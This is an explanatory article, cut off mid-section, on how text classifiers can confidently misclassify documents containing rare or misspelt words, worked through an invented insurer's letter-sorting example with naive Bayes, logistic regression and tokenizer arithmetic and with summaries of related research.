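# High-confidence misclassification of documents containing rare or misspelt words

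## What the failure is

High-confidence misclassification of documents containing rare or misspelt words is a failure of automatic text classifiers. The classifier sorts the great majority of documents correctly, but it misclassifies nearly every document that contains one particular word, and assigns a high probability to each wrong answer. Many organisations let software act alone on high-probability answers and send only the doubtful ones to staff, so no one looks at the affected documents, and the errors continue for as long as documents containing the word arrive. The word may look ordinary to a human reader. It could be a product name that few customers ever mention, or a typing slip that somebody saved into a template.

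### From text to decision

A document classifier is a program that reads a document's text and assigns it a class from a fixed list. It also gives a probability for that class, called its confidence. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, characters or bytes, depending on the design.

Each year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 written descriptions of injuries and illnesses at work, and it has to assign standard codes to each one before it can count anything. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet floor while mopping a gym and fractured an arm. The codes for that report are janitor (the occupation), fracture (the nature of the injury), arm (the part of the body), fall by slipping (the event) and surface (the source). Before the 2014 survey, people did all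 of this coding.

In training, the program learns its behaviour from examples. The bureau gave a learning algorithm large quantities of reports that already had codes, and the algorithm calculated how strongly words, pairs of words and other features went with each code. Nobody has to write a rule that "mopping" points to a janitor, because any such link comes from the examples. After training comes deployment, when the program runs on new documents that nobody has coded yet. The learned associations stay fixed until someone retrains the program, even though the people who write the documents keep changing how they write.

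The bureau set a confidence threshold in advance and automatically assigned only the codes whose confidence exceeded it. In the 2014 survey, the program supplied 26% of the occupation codes and no other types of code. For 2021 and 2022, it supplied about 92% of all codes.

Developers now put the same kind of gate around large language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small extra component to estimate whether each answer was right. With the cut-off at 0.5, the gate let through 76% of the correct answers. Of all the answers it let through, 95% were correct, and the other 5% would have gone into use unchecked. The test used one small model and almost only reading-comprehension questions, so the figures do not carry over to letter sorting, but in both cases the gate lets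 high-scoring outputs through and a reviewer checks the rest.

### An insurer and a missing letter

In a constructed example with invented figures, an insurer sorts its incoming letters into two classes, "complaint" and "routine". Its developers trained the classifier on 100,000 past letters, half from each class. Four of these letters contain the word "acount", because one branch misspelt "account" in a template, and all four are routine. The branch now uses the same template for complaints.

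The insurer receives a million letters a month. About 100 of them contain "acount", and all of these are complaints. The classifier labels about 90 of them as routine with confidence above 95%, the insurer's threshold for skipping human review, so no clerk opens them. It either labels the other ten or so as complaints or gives them a confidence below the threshold, which sends them to a clerk.

With two classes, one confidence threshold amounts to two cut-offs on a single score. Let *p* be the probability, according to the classifier, that a letter is a complaint. Above 0.95 the system files the letter as a complaint, below 0.05 it files it as routine, and everything in between goes to a clerk. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how many errors a scheme like this should let through. A letter in the automatic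 "routine" pile has a chance *p* of being a complaint after all, so:

expected complaints lost in the routine pile = the sum of *p* over all letters with *p* below 0.05

For a hundred such letters the sum is less than five, but for the hundred "acount" letters the real number is about 90. Muric and Minton assume that reviewers never err and that scores match the actual frequencies (calibration). The second assumption can hold quite well over a whole month's post but fail badly for these hundred letters.

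### Why the unchecked errors cost more

An error below the threshold usually does little harm. A clerk opens the letter, sees that the customer is complaining and moves it to the right pile, and the insurer loses a few minutes. Clerks can also miss errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) is a theoretical paper on how to test software that extracts data from invoices and bank statements. It proposes counting the machine errors that a reviewer corrects separately from those that a reviewer accepts. Although clerks make mistakes, they catch some of the errors below the threshold, whereas nobody reads the letters above it.

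Insurers have a good reason to filter emails with a confidence threshold, since this could greatly reduce the number that claim handlers read. In Milliman's *Classification of insurance claim emails*, a consultancy's case study of a health insurer, nearly 45% of incoming emails went to claim handlers, although only about 14% were thought to need one. The case study describes the real challenge as not missing the important emails, and a filter that confidently misclassifies an important email would keep it from the handlers.

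Such errors come to light by themselves only if the true label, meaning the class a competent person would assign, gets back to the people who run the classifier. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, contrasts two cases. A bank that misses a fraudulent card payment will eventually hear about it from the cardholder, but a firm that screens web pages for advertisers usually never finds out that it passed a page of hate speech as harmless.

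Letter sorting lies somewhere between the two. A customer whose complaint got no answer may write again or go to a regulator, but nothing in the second letter identifies the sorting program as the cause. Misfiled letters can also sit in an archive for a long time. Groll, Punsmann and Zeldin (2026), in *Text Data Analysis and Classification Methods*, studied 14,575 customer letters from a large German life insurer, covering roughly five years, to learn why customers cancel. While reading them, they noticed that the company's existing classification of the letters was flawed. Their paper does not trace the misfiling to any particular word, so it is evidence only of how long such mistakes can go unnoticed.

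### Three conditions

The failure is present when predictions are wrong, their confidence is above the threshold, and the misclassified documents share a token.

The shared token needs some care, because thousands of unrelated errors also share the word "the". What matters is how common the errors are among the documents that contain the token. The set of all documents with some stated feature is a slice, and here the feature is the token. The quantity to look at is then:

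share of high-confidence errors in the slice = (documents in the slice with a wrong prediction and confidence above the threshold) ÷ (all documents in the slice)

For "acount" this share is about 90 ÷ 100, or 90%. Nearly every letter contains "the", so the share for that word is close to the classifier's overall rate of confident error. A high share does not prove that the token causes the errors, since letters from one template have other wording in common. But the insurer can use it to find the affected letters and examine them together.

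Much of the literature uses the term "unknown unknowns" for errors that meet the conditions on wrongness and confidence, whether or not they share a token. The phrase comes from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Attenberg and colleagues quoted it at the start of their account of the crowdsourcing experiment that made these errors a research subject. A low-confidence error is a known unknown, because the low score warns staff that the answer may be wrong and, in a gated system, sends the document to a person. The score of an unknown unknown gives no such warning.

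Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) treat this as a search problem in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They pick a class for which false predictions are harmful, collect every item that the classifier assigned to it with confidence above a threshold, and look for the errors among them. For the insurer, that class is "routine", and the items are all the letters that no clerk has opened. Within this set, the scores are typically of little help in telling correct filings from wrong ones, so someone who can supply true labels has to read the letters, and can read only a limited number.

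A single unusual document can be an unknown unknown, so the term covers more than failures that involve a shared token. But Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by biased training data tend to occur in clusters. Their example is an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in those pictures, so the classifier may come to rely on it, even though the shape of the nose or the presence of whiskers would have been a better guide. It then labels white dogs as cats with high confidence. In the insurer's post, "acount" has the same role as the white coat.

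### Other kinds of error that resemble it

Every classifier makes scattered mistakes, some of which also involve misspellings. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to software that extracts information from medical records. It divides errors into systematic ones, which have one cause and can be corrected with one fix, and random ones, which have no common cause. It counts novel misspellings as random. That seems right for a slip that one writer makes once, but "acount" seems systematic because a template repeats it. Oh lists "lansaper", for "landscaper", among the Bureau of Labor Statistics' difficulties with its injury reports. Whether that error is random or systematic would depend on how many employers write it and whether the classifier makes the same mistake each time.

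Ambiguous documents are a different matter. When two experts at the bureau coded exactly the same injury reports, they agreed only about 70% of the time. Where competent people disagree to that extent, the true label is itself unsettled, and a low confidence would be the sensible output. The "acount" letters are plain complaints. Human readers get through misspelt text with little effort and sometimes without realising that it contains errors, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report from research on reading. Any clerk who opened one of the 90 letters would file it correctly. (The same fluency has a drawback. A clerk who does see one of the other ten letters may move it to the right pile without noticing the missing "c", and then nobody learns of the pattern.)

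A general decline in accuracy also starts with changes in what people write. Patterson and colleagues describe how new terms such as "Zika" enter medical records and how coding systems and documentation guidelines change, so a system that nobody updates can get worse. A regular check of overall accuracy will show the decline if it is broad enough. But the 90 misfiled letters are 0.009% of the insurer's monthly post, so they would hardly ever change an accuracy figure given to one decimal place.

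The failure stays hidden only if the documents containing the new word are also a small share of the total. In 2020 "covid" was new to the bureau's classifier, but it was also common. The bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, citing both the novelty and the prevalence of these cases. The program assigned 90% of occupation codes in 2019 and 65% in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The bureau later added COVID-19 cases to the training material. Nobody at the insurer has a comparable reason to single out documents containing "acount".

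### Three routes to it

A token may have appeared in only a few training documents, all of one class, so that the classifier treats it as evidence for that class. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) found that image classifiers could learn such a link from one to three altered pictures among 50,000 or more. A misspelling may also hide the word that mattered, as when a customer writes "complant" in an otherwise polite letter and the classifier has only the other words to go on. Or the token may have been so rare in training that the model never learned a stable meaning for it, and its effect on the prediction is then close to accidental.

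The insurer's four routine letters are an example of the classifier seeing a token a few times with one class. The routes can overlap, because the misspelling "lansaper" keeps the classifier from recognising "landscaper" and is also a rare token.

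## How a classifier comes to rely on a word it has seen a few times

Whether a classifier learns anything from a word that appears in only four of 100,000 letters depends on how the training algorithm turns counts into weights. For simpler classifiers, this can be worked out with a short calculation. The problem begins in the training data, however, because many rare words in a large vocabulary are associated with one class by chance.

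### Words that fall into one class by chance

Suppose that a token has nothing to do with the class of a letter, that it occurs in *k* training letters, and that half of all letters are complaints. Each of the *k* letters is then like a coin toss. All of them are complaints with probability (1/2)^k, all of them are routine with the same probability, and therefore:

probability that the token occurs in one class only = 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

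For *k* = 4 this probability is one in eight. If 40,000 tokens each occur in four of the insurer's training letters, about 5,000 of them will look like perfect indicators, roughly 2,500 for each class. The probability falls fast as *k* grows, to one in 512 for a token in ten letters and about one in 560 trillion for a token in fifty.

The coin-toss assumption underestimates how often a rare word appears in only one class, because it treats the documents containing the word as independent. The four "acount" letters share a template, so once the first was routine, the other three were almost certain to be routine too. For words that spread through templates, signatures or a faulty scanner, the share that falls into one class must be well above one in eight.

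The counts alone do not separate luck from meaning. If "ombudsman" occurs in four complaints and "acount" in four routine letters, the two words have mirror-image counts, although a claims handler would see at once that only the first has any bearing on the class. (A statistical test has little to work with at four occurrences either.)

*LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examines how often single tokens reveal the class in ordinary datasets. It uses conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the token is known. With two classes, this is zero for a token that occurs in only one class and one bit for a token that occurs equally in both. In a collection of film reviews and a set of multiple-choice questions, most tokens had high entropy, so they were of little use in predicting the class. But the analysis excluded every token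 that occurred in fewer than 50 texts. Tokens above that cut-off almost never fall entirely in one class by chance. "acount" and all 5,000 lucky tokens in the example are below it, so the results don't apply to them.

### What naive Bayes makes of four letters

Naive Bayes is an old, simple method of text classification whose weights can be calculated by hand. The steps here follow Stanford's lecture slides, *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*. The method ignores word order and keeps only how often each word occurs. For each class, it estimates the probability of each word from the training letters. To classify a new letter, it multiplies the probabilities of all the letter's words under each class, as if the words occurred independently, and then multiplies the result by that class's share of the training data. It assigns the letter to the class with the larger product.

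The estimate for one word is:

probability of the word in a class = (occurrences of the word in the class + *a*) ÷ (all word occurrences in the class + *a* × vocabulary size)

The smoothing constant *a* is the number of imaginary occurrences of each word added to each class. Without smoothing, "acount" would have probability zero among complaints, so the whole product for "complaint" would be zero, whatever other words the letter contained.

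The influence of "acount" is the ratio of its two estimates. Assume that each of the four letters contains it once and that both classes contain the same total number of words. The denominators then cancel:

factor by which one "acount" multiplies the odds of "routine" = (4 + *a*) ÷ (0 + *a*)

Now let a complaint arrive on the branch's template. Its other words favour "complaint" by 10 to 1, and it contains "acount" once. What happens to it depends on *a*:

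| Smoothing constant *a* | Factor for "acount" | Resulting probability of "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 80.4% |
| 0.01 | 401 | 97.6% |
| 0.0001 | 40,001 | 99.98% |

With *a* = 1, the classifier still labels the letter "complaint", but its confidence is only 67%, below the insurer's 95% threshold, so the letter goes to a clerk. With *a* = 0.01, it labels the letter "routine" with confidence above the threshold, and no clerk opens it. At that setting, the other words would have to favour "complaint" by more than about 21 to 1 to bring the confidence below the threshold, and by more than 401 to 1 to change the label.

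The same arithmetic applies to the example in the Stanford slides, which has five one-line film reviews as training data and the test sentence "predictable with no fun". "With" never occurred in training, so the method drops it. Each of the other three words occurred once, "predictable" and "no" in negative reviews and "fun" in a positive one. With *a* = 1, the probability of "negative" is about 65%. Recalculating it with *a* = 0.01 gives 97.6%.

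In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003) call *a* = 1 common practice. When they looked for news stories about barley, however, a value of 0.0001 with a suitably shifted decision threshold gave as low an error rate as any other they tried. Tuning *a* can greatly improve accuracy. On one collection of documents in 105 industry classes, their standard version got 58.2% right, while another team that had tuned the smoothing reached 84.8%. Rennie and colleagues got similar results once they tuned it too, but they do not report whether the best value was above or below 1. Developers tune *a* for overall accuracy, though, which four letters barely affect, so a setting that is excellent for the post as a whole can easily be a bad one for "acount".

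Repeating a misspelling makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. With *a* = 1, one "acount" did not change the answer. Three multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the letter is wrongly classified as "routine" at 92.6%, though it still goes to a clerk. A fourth raises the figure to 98.4%. Naive Bayes treats each occurrence as independent evidence, but a word that appears once in a document is more likely to appear again. Rennie and colleagues calculated that, under the method's assumptions, an average word should occur nine times in one document with probability 10^−21.28. In their data, the actual figure was 10^−4.34. Misspellings may well repeat too, for example when a template misspells the same word in its heading and first line. The Stanford slides describe a variant that counts each word at most once per document, so three slips have no more effect than one.

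Different words from one source add up in the same way. Rennie and colleagues give the example of documents about Boston and San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, but the method counts them as two pieces of evidence, so it classifies a text that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times as a San Francisco text. If the branch's template also contained "referance", and that misspelling also appeared only in the same four training letters, the two misspellings together would multiply the odds by 401 × 401, or about 160,000.

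A word's influence also begins abruptly. A word that never occurred in training has no effect, because the method drops it. At *a* = 0.01, a single occurrence in a routine letter gives a factor of 101, and each further one adds 100. The first occurrence in a complaint has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. If one training complaint had contained "acount", the factor would have been 4.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 4 instead of 401.

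### A weight with no upper limit

Rennie and colleagues point out that naive Bayes decides by a weighted sum of word counts, and that logistic regression, another standard method, uses a sum of the same form. In naive Bayes, the weight of "acount" is the natural logarithm of its factor, 401, which is about 6.0. Logistic regression has no such formula for its weights, so training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a total that is large when the classifier gives the correct classes low probabilities.

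Let *w* be the weight of "acount" and *r* the sum that the other words of a letter contribute, with positive numbers favouring "routine". Then:

probability of "routine" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r + w))

The loss for a routine letter is minus the logarithm of that probability, which equals ln(1 + e^−(r + w)). Only the terms for the four "acount" letters depend on *w*. The slope of the total with respect to *w* is:

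slope = −[(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + (1 − p₄)]

Here p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of "routine" that the classifier currently gives the four letters. A probability of this form is always below 1, so the slope is always negative, and raising *w* always lowers the loss. A complaint containing "acount" would add a positive term to the slope, but the training data has none. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite *w*. The weight keeps growing for as long as training runs, though more and more slowly, so its final value depends on when the developers stop.

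A developer seems to have had a similar problem, described in *DIETClassifier overfitting to individual words*, a thread on the user forum of the chatbot toolkit Rasa. The classifier sorted users' questions by purpose. One class, about registration, had 40 training examples, 12 of which contained "need". After 20 passes through the training data, the classifier labelled the one-word message "need" a registration question with a confidence of 0.62, and after 40 passes with a confidence of 0.94. Someone replied that this was typical of such classifiers and advised adding the word to examples of the other classes as well. The thread is one person's account, and not all of it fits this pattern, since the developer also found words that occurred almost equally often in two classes and still got a high confidence for one of them.

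The usual way to stop the growth is an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2) × w² to the loss, so that large weights cost something. The constant λ sets the strength. At the new minimum, the pull of the four letters and the pull of the penalty are equal:

λ × *w* = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + (1 − p₄)

The right-hand side is less than 4, so *w* must be less than 4/λ. If the other words in the four letters are neutral (*r* = 0), solving the equation with λ = 1 gives a weight of 1.04, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. The factor rises to 88 with λ = 0.01 and to about 620 with λ = 0.001, which is worse than naive Bayes at *a* = 0.01.

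The penalty limits the factor for a rare word far more than for a common one, which is roughly how a sensible person would weigh them. At λ = 1, a word that occurred in 20,000 routine letters and no complaints would get a factor of about 2,500, against 2.8 for "acount", because 20,000 letters offset the penalty instead of four.

Logistic regression has the further advantage of fitting all the words' weights together. The other words in the four routine letters probably also indicate "routine". If those words alone give "routine" a probability of 90%, a weight on "acount" can reduce the loss only a little, and at λ = 0.01 the word's factor is about 16 instead of 88. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, so it makes no such adjustment. The same four letters can therefore give "acount" a harmless weight or a dangerous one, depending on the method and on a constant that the developers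 chose for other reasons.

### Weighting words by their rarity

Many text classifiers do not work with raw counts. Before training, their developers multiply each count by the word's inverse document frequency:

adjusted count = count × ln(number of letters ÷ number of letters that contain the word)

The multiplier is ln(100,000 ÷ 4) = 10.1 for "acount" and ln(100,000 ÷ 20,000) = 1.6 for a word that appears in 20,000 letters. This weighting comes from document search. Rennie and colleagues adopted it for classification because common words are unlikely to have much to do with the class, yet small random differences in their frequency can create what they call "fictitious correlations". Common words occur so often that even a small error in their weights can decide many cases. This reasoning is sound for common words, but the multiplier also increases the influence of rare words, which are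 the most likely to correlate perfectly with a class by chance.

In naive Bayes, the adjustment raises the training count of "acount" from 4 to 40.5. With *a* = 1, the factor rises from 5 to 41.5, and the predicted probability that the complaint from the earlier table is "routine" rises from 33% to 81%.

The effect on logistic regression is less obvious. The penalty applies to the weight, but the score depends on the weight times the adjusted count. With a multiplier of 10.1, "acount" needs only a tenth of the weight to move the score by a given amount, and because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, that movement costs only about a hundredth as much. A penalty of λ = 1 then acts on "acount" like one of λ = 0.01, and its factor goes from 2.8 to about 90. The adjustment therefore cancels most of the protection that the L2 penalty gave. (Developers often go on to scale each document's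 counts to a common length. This shrinks all the numbers in a letter but keeps the proportions between its words, so the exact factors would differ.)

Rennie and colleagues found that the adjustment improved accuracy, but it seemed to matter less than their other two changes to the counts, which reduced the weight of repeated words and corrected for differences in document length. Leaving out the adjustment might reduce accuracy only slightly.

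### One to three pictures in 50,000

A neural network passes the input through several layers of weights, so there is no single weight for "acount". Nobody can solve for the result by hand, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The experiments closest to the insurer's case used pictures.

Yang and colleagues begin with a case from earlier research. After training on a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background, a face classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher likelihood for any picture with a pink background. To measure how few examples such a link requires, they used three standard datasets: handwritten digits and items of clothing, with 60,000 training images each, and small colour photographs, with 50,000. They added a fixed pattern to randomly chosen training images of a target class, such as the digit zero, varying the number of altered images from none, one and three up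 to several thousand. Of the seven patterns they tested, three were small marks, three were random noise of different strengths spread over the whole image, and one resembled the main feature of the digit one. For each setting they trained five networks from different random starts.

Their measure, the spurious score, compares the network's output for each test image with and without the pattern:

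spurious score = share of test images for which (probability of the target class with the pattern) − (probability without it) > ε

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for all three collections.

For the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly between zero and three altered training images in all six combinations of collection and target class, and in some cases a single image was enough. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, however many training images were altered. Across all the networks, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for digits, between 85.9% and 90.3% for clothing and between 87.6% and 89.3% for photographs, so a developer could not have used it to tell which networks had learned the pattern.

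A network can have a high spurious score without making confident errors. An image whose probability for the target class rises from 20% to 31% counts towards the score, even though the prediction may not change. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on test images from the other classes after adding the pattern. Accuracy was somewhat lower even for networks trained without the pattern, because strong noise disturbs any network. It fell further only once the number of altered training images reached about 10 to 100. For an insurer concerned about wrong answers above a confidence threshold, this second range is probably the better guide.

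The more a pattern changed the pixels, the more readily the networks learned it, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between the two. With fewer than 100 altered images, only the simplest type of network learned the small mark used to compare designs. Networks with an image-specific design needed somewhat more examples, and the larger of these, tested on the photographs, did not learn it at all. Networks with more weights were not always more susceptible.

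It is hard to say which pattern a misspelling resembles. Like a small mark in a corner, it takes up little of the input, perhaps one word in a letter of 300. But it is identical each time, and in a word-count classifier it has its own input, which is zero for every other letter. Yang and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that this consistency matters a lot. They studied a simple linear model and found that the pattern's influence jumps as soon as the share of altered examples exceeds zero, provided that the pattern is strong compared with the random variation in the same part of the input. The input for "acount" has no such variation. The jump resembles the one in naive Bayes, where a single occurrence raised the factor from 1 to 101. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their analysis holds for neural networks.

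Added noise and marks are artificial, so the team also tested photographs of 60 kinds of object in natural contexts such as autumn, rock or water. They removed one context from the training data, then put back a few pictures from it, all showing the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures were enough to make the network assign significantly more of the other objects in that context to that class. This happened even though the network had already been trained on a large general image collection.

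Adding an L2 penalty or random input noise during training reduced the spurious score without much loss of accuracy. The result for the L2 penalty agrees with the calculation for logistic regression, since the penalty keeps weights small when only a few examples support them. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, reduced the score only when accuracy also fell. None of the three removed the effect completely.

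Deleting the altered images afterwards did not work either. Yang and colleagues continued training without them for another 70 passes, the same number as in the original training, and the scores stayed about the same. A second method, which estimates the effect of the deleted images and subtracts it, did no better. The formula for logistic regression suggests a possible reason. If the insurer deleted the four letters and continued training, no remaining letter would contain "acount". Without a penalty, the loss would then not depend on that word's weight, so the weight would not change. The same may be true inside a neural network, which would explain the result, but this is a guess.

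### From pictures to text

Yang and colleagues studied only images, which they list as a limitation. Recent work on text shows that a single token can dominate a neural classifier's predictions, but mostly when it appears in far more than four training examples.

Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they took models that already had general training and trained them further, in this case to classify text. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than full training because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. They were concerned about leftover material in the data, such as markup or template text, that happens to occur with one class. In one test, a date appeared only in the training texts of one class, and they then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. An ordinary model had assigned 14,003 of the test texts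 to the first class and 10,997 to the second. The model that had learned to link the date with the first class assigned 24,686 to the first and 314 to the second. When the date went with the second class instead, the model assigned 512 to the first and 24,488 to the second.

One token per text was enough to take over the classifier's predictions almost completely. Every training text of the class contained that token, a date, so it predicted the class better than anything else in the text. The team also tested lower shares of texts with the token, down to 25%, where the reliance on it was weaker but still measurable and increased with the rank. When the extra tokens made up a tenth of each text, a higher rank reduced the reliance instead. In a later thesis at Brown University, Mateos Salles reports the same reversal in work that covers images as well as text. A lone misspelling is closer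 to the single-token case, where more trainable weights increased the reliance.

Other work on text also looks at cues that appear in a similarly large share of the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) covers cues such as the presence of a particular word, at 10% and 90% of the training data. Ten per cent of the insurer's training set would be 10,000 letters. According to *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a token linked to one class can dominate a model's predictions whether it got into the data by accident or on purpose.

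The closest evidence on text for learning from a handful of examples comes from a different task, predicting the next word. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on single odd passages and then looked for traces of them in unrelated sentences. One of the 1,320 passages ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The team measured this spill-over by dividing the keyword's probability after learning by its probability before, then averaging that ratio over a set of sentences on the same theme. In most experiments, the passage was in every batch of eight training texts for 20 to 40 batches in a row. But when they showed it only once in every 20 batches, three showings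 were enough for the effect to appear.

How far a keyword spread depended on how unlikely it was in its passage. Keywords spread if the model had given them a probability below about one in a thousand at that point in the text, and hardly spread if the probability was higher. This held for three families of models. To check that the low probability was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the worst passages so that the text led up to the keyword more gradually. The spread fell by a median of 75% in one family of models and 50% in the other two, although the models still learned the passages. The team could not explain why this happens.

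I think a misspelling can be a surprising string of letters without having a strong effect on a language model that has been turned into a classifier.

In those experiments, the model had to produce the surprising word. A letter classifier produces a class, and "acount" is only part of its input. The equivalent of a surprising keyword would be a surprising label, such as "routine" on a letter that reads like a complaint. The four "acount" letters read like the routine letters they are, so a fine-tuned model would probably classify them correctly from their other words and learn little from the misspelling. Logistic regression behaved the same way when the other words already gave 90%. A rare word may be more dangerous when the letter containing it is mislabelled.

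None of these studies trained a neural text classifier on a token that occurred in one to ten texts of a single class and then measured its confident errors. For naive Bayes with light smoothing and logistic regression with a weak penalty, arithmetic is enough to show that such a token can cause them. For fine-tuned language models, a strong effect from four letters is plausible, but none of these studies has shown it.

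General training gives limited protection against misleading cues. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why models with such training cope better with these cues, using two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. They found that these models generalise well from a small number of counterexamples in the training data, which are cases where the cue is present but the usual answer is wrong. Where counterexamples were scarce, the models did as poorly as ones trained from scratch, and the insurer's training letters contain no counterexamples for "acount".

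## What a misspelling does between the text and the prediction

Unlike "acount", the misspelling "complant" may never have occurred in the training data. It can still cause a wrong prediction, because the classifier learned a weight for "complaint" and may have no way to connect the two spellings. How much information about the intended word is kept depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and on how well the classifier can use those tokens.

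Suppose one of the insurer's customers writes a friendly letter. She thanks the staff for their help with a form, encloses a document and then asks them to treat the letter as a "complant" about a late payment. Assume that the correctly spelt word would multiply the odds of the class "complaint" by 500, and that all her other words together favour "routine" by 25 to 1:

with "complaint": odds of "complaint" = 500 ÷ 25 = 20 to 1, or 95.2%

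with the word lost: odds of "routine" = 25 to 1, or 96.2%

Both figures are above the insurer's 95% threshold, so the missing "i" moves the letter from the automatic complaint pile to the automatic routine pile.

### A list of whole words

Older and simpler classifiers work from a fixed list of words, usually compiled from the training data. The misspelling "complant" is not on the list, so naive Bayes drops it, keeps no record that a word was there, and classifies the letter from the remaining words.

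Other classifiers replace every unlisted word with a single "unknown" symbol. This preserves the word's position and the number of unlisted words in the letter, but "complant" gets the same symbol as a surname or the name of a medicine. Developers usually train the symbol by substituting it for the rarest words in the training data, so it acquires a weight like any other token. If unlisted words make up 2% of the text in routine letters and 1% in complaints, perhaps because routine letters contain more names and reference codes, each unknown symbol doubles the odds of "routine" in naive Bayes. The odds for the customer's letter would then rise from 25:1 to 50:1, a 98.0% probability of "routine".

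*How Much Noise in Text is too Much*, an older study of document classifiers, gives an example from spam filtering in which "exciting offer, get a free laptop" becomes "excitinng ofer get a tree lap top". "Excitinng" and "ofer" are not in the classifier's vocabulary, so it loses some of the evidence for spam. But "tree", "lap" and "top" are real words, and the classifier has probably learned weights for them from very different emails.

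The difference affects which of the insurer's letters are misclassified. If a misspelling simply removes a word, the prediction depends on the remaining text and is wrong only when that text points to the wrong class. A letter full of angry sentences would still be classified as a complaint without the word "complaint". But if the misspelling produces other tokens with associations of their own, they can push the prediction towards a class that nothing in the letter's meaning supports, and even the angry letter may be misclassified.

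Missing and extra spaces can have either effect. *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors* (Bast, Hertel and Mohamed, 2020) cites an earlier count in which they make up 15% of the misspellings in text typed by people. They are also common in scanned documents. A classifier that relies on word statistics has no entry for a wrongly divided word, which can lead to a wrong classification. One of the paper's examples, "hel low ord", contains the ordinary word "low", which the writer never intended.

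### Pieces of words

Language models and the classifiers built on them mostly use subword tokenizers. A subword tokenizer has a list of strings, often tens of thousands, that occur frequently in a large collection of text. Common words are on the list whole, and the tokenizer splits any other word into pieces that are on the list. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) gives the example of "playing", which the tokenizer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, would split into "play" and "##ing". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

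Splitting "playing" into "play" and "ing" loses little information, because both pieces serve the same function here as in other words. A misspelling has no such natural place to split. Suppose that "complaint" is in the tokenizer's vocabulary and that the tokenizer splits "complant" into "com" and "##plant" (an invented example). The classifier still receives eight of the nine letters, but not the token "complaint", to which training attached all the evidence.

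The piece "##plant" also occurs in "transplant" and "implant". If the insurer sells health cover, most letters with those words may be routine claims, so the piece could favour "routine" even in a letter that has nothing to do with surgery. A neural network can avoid this because it processes each piece together with its neighbours, which lets "##plant" have one effect after "trans" and another after "com". But the network needs examples of "complant" to learn this, and there will be more examples of a misspelling that many people make than of one made by a single branch.

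Some evidence suggests that a familiar fragment can determine the label of an unfamiliar word. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested three tools that search text for personal data such as names, addresses and card numbers. Two of them, spaCy and Presidio, often mislabelled invented place names as people when part of the name resembled a person's name, as in "South Melissaside" and "East David". These names were rare, not misspelt, and the paper gives no count of the errors. Still, "Melissa" in a place name seems to affect the label much as "plant" does in "complant".

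### Characters and bytes

A model that takes single characters as tokens receives "complant" as eight letters, all of which occur in the same order in "complaint". If the classifier has learned to respond to the string "compla", the misspelling does no harm.

Character models usually have a list too, though a much shorter one. Bast and colleagues kept the 200 most frequent characters and replaced all others with an "unknown" symbol, so an unusual accented letter can still disappear. Byte models avoid this because all digital text consists of bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values.

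A character model loses almost no information when it reads a misspelt word, but it still has to learn that two different strings mean the same thing. Bast and colleagues built character models for restoring missing spaces and removing extra ones, and found it crucial to train them on text with spelling errors. They replaced each word with a misspelling with 10% probability, taking many of the misspellings from a collection of more than 200,000 that people had made. Their task was not classification, but classifiers probably need similar training. A character model trained only on correctly spelt text can read every letter of "complant", but it has no examples from which to learn how to handle the misspelling, so it helps less with such words.

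### Why tokens with little training are unreliable

A neural network stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and calculates with these numbers instead of the token itself. The embedding is random at first. In the simplest design, training changes it only when the token occurs in the text:

embedding after training = random starting values + the sum of the adjustments from each occurrence

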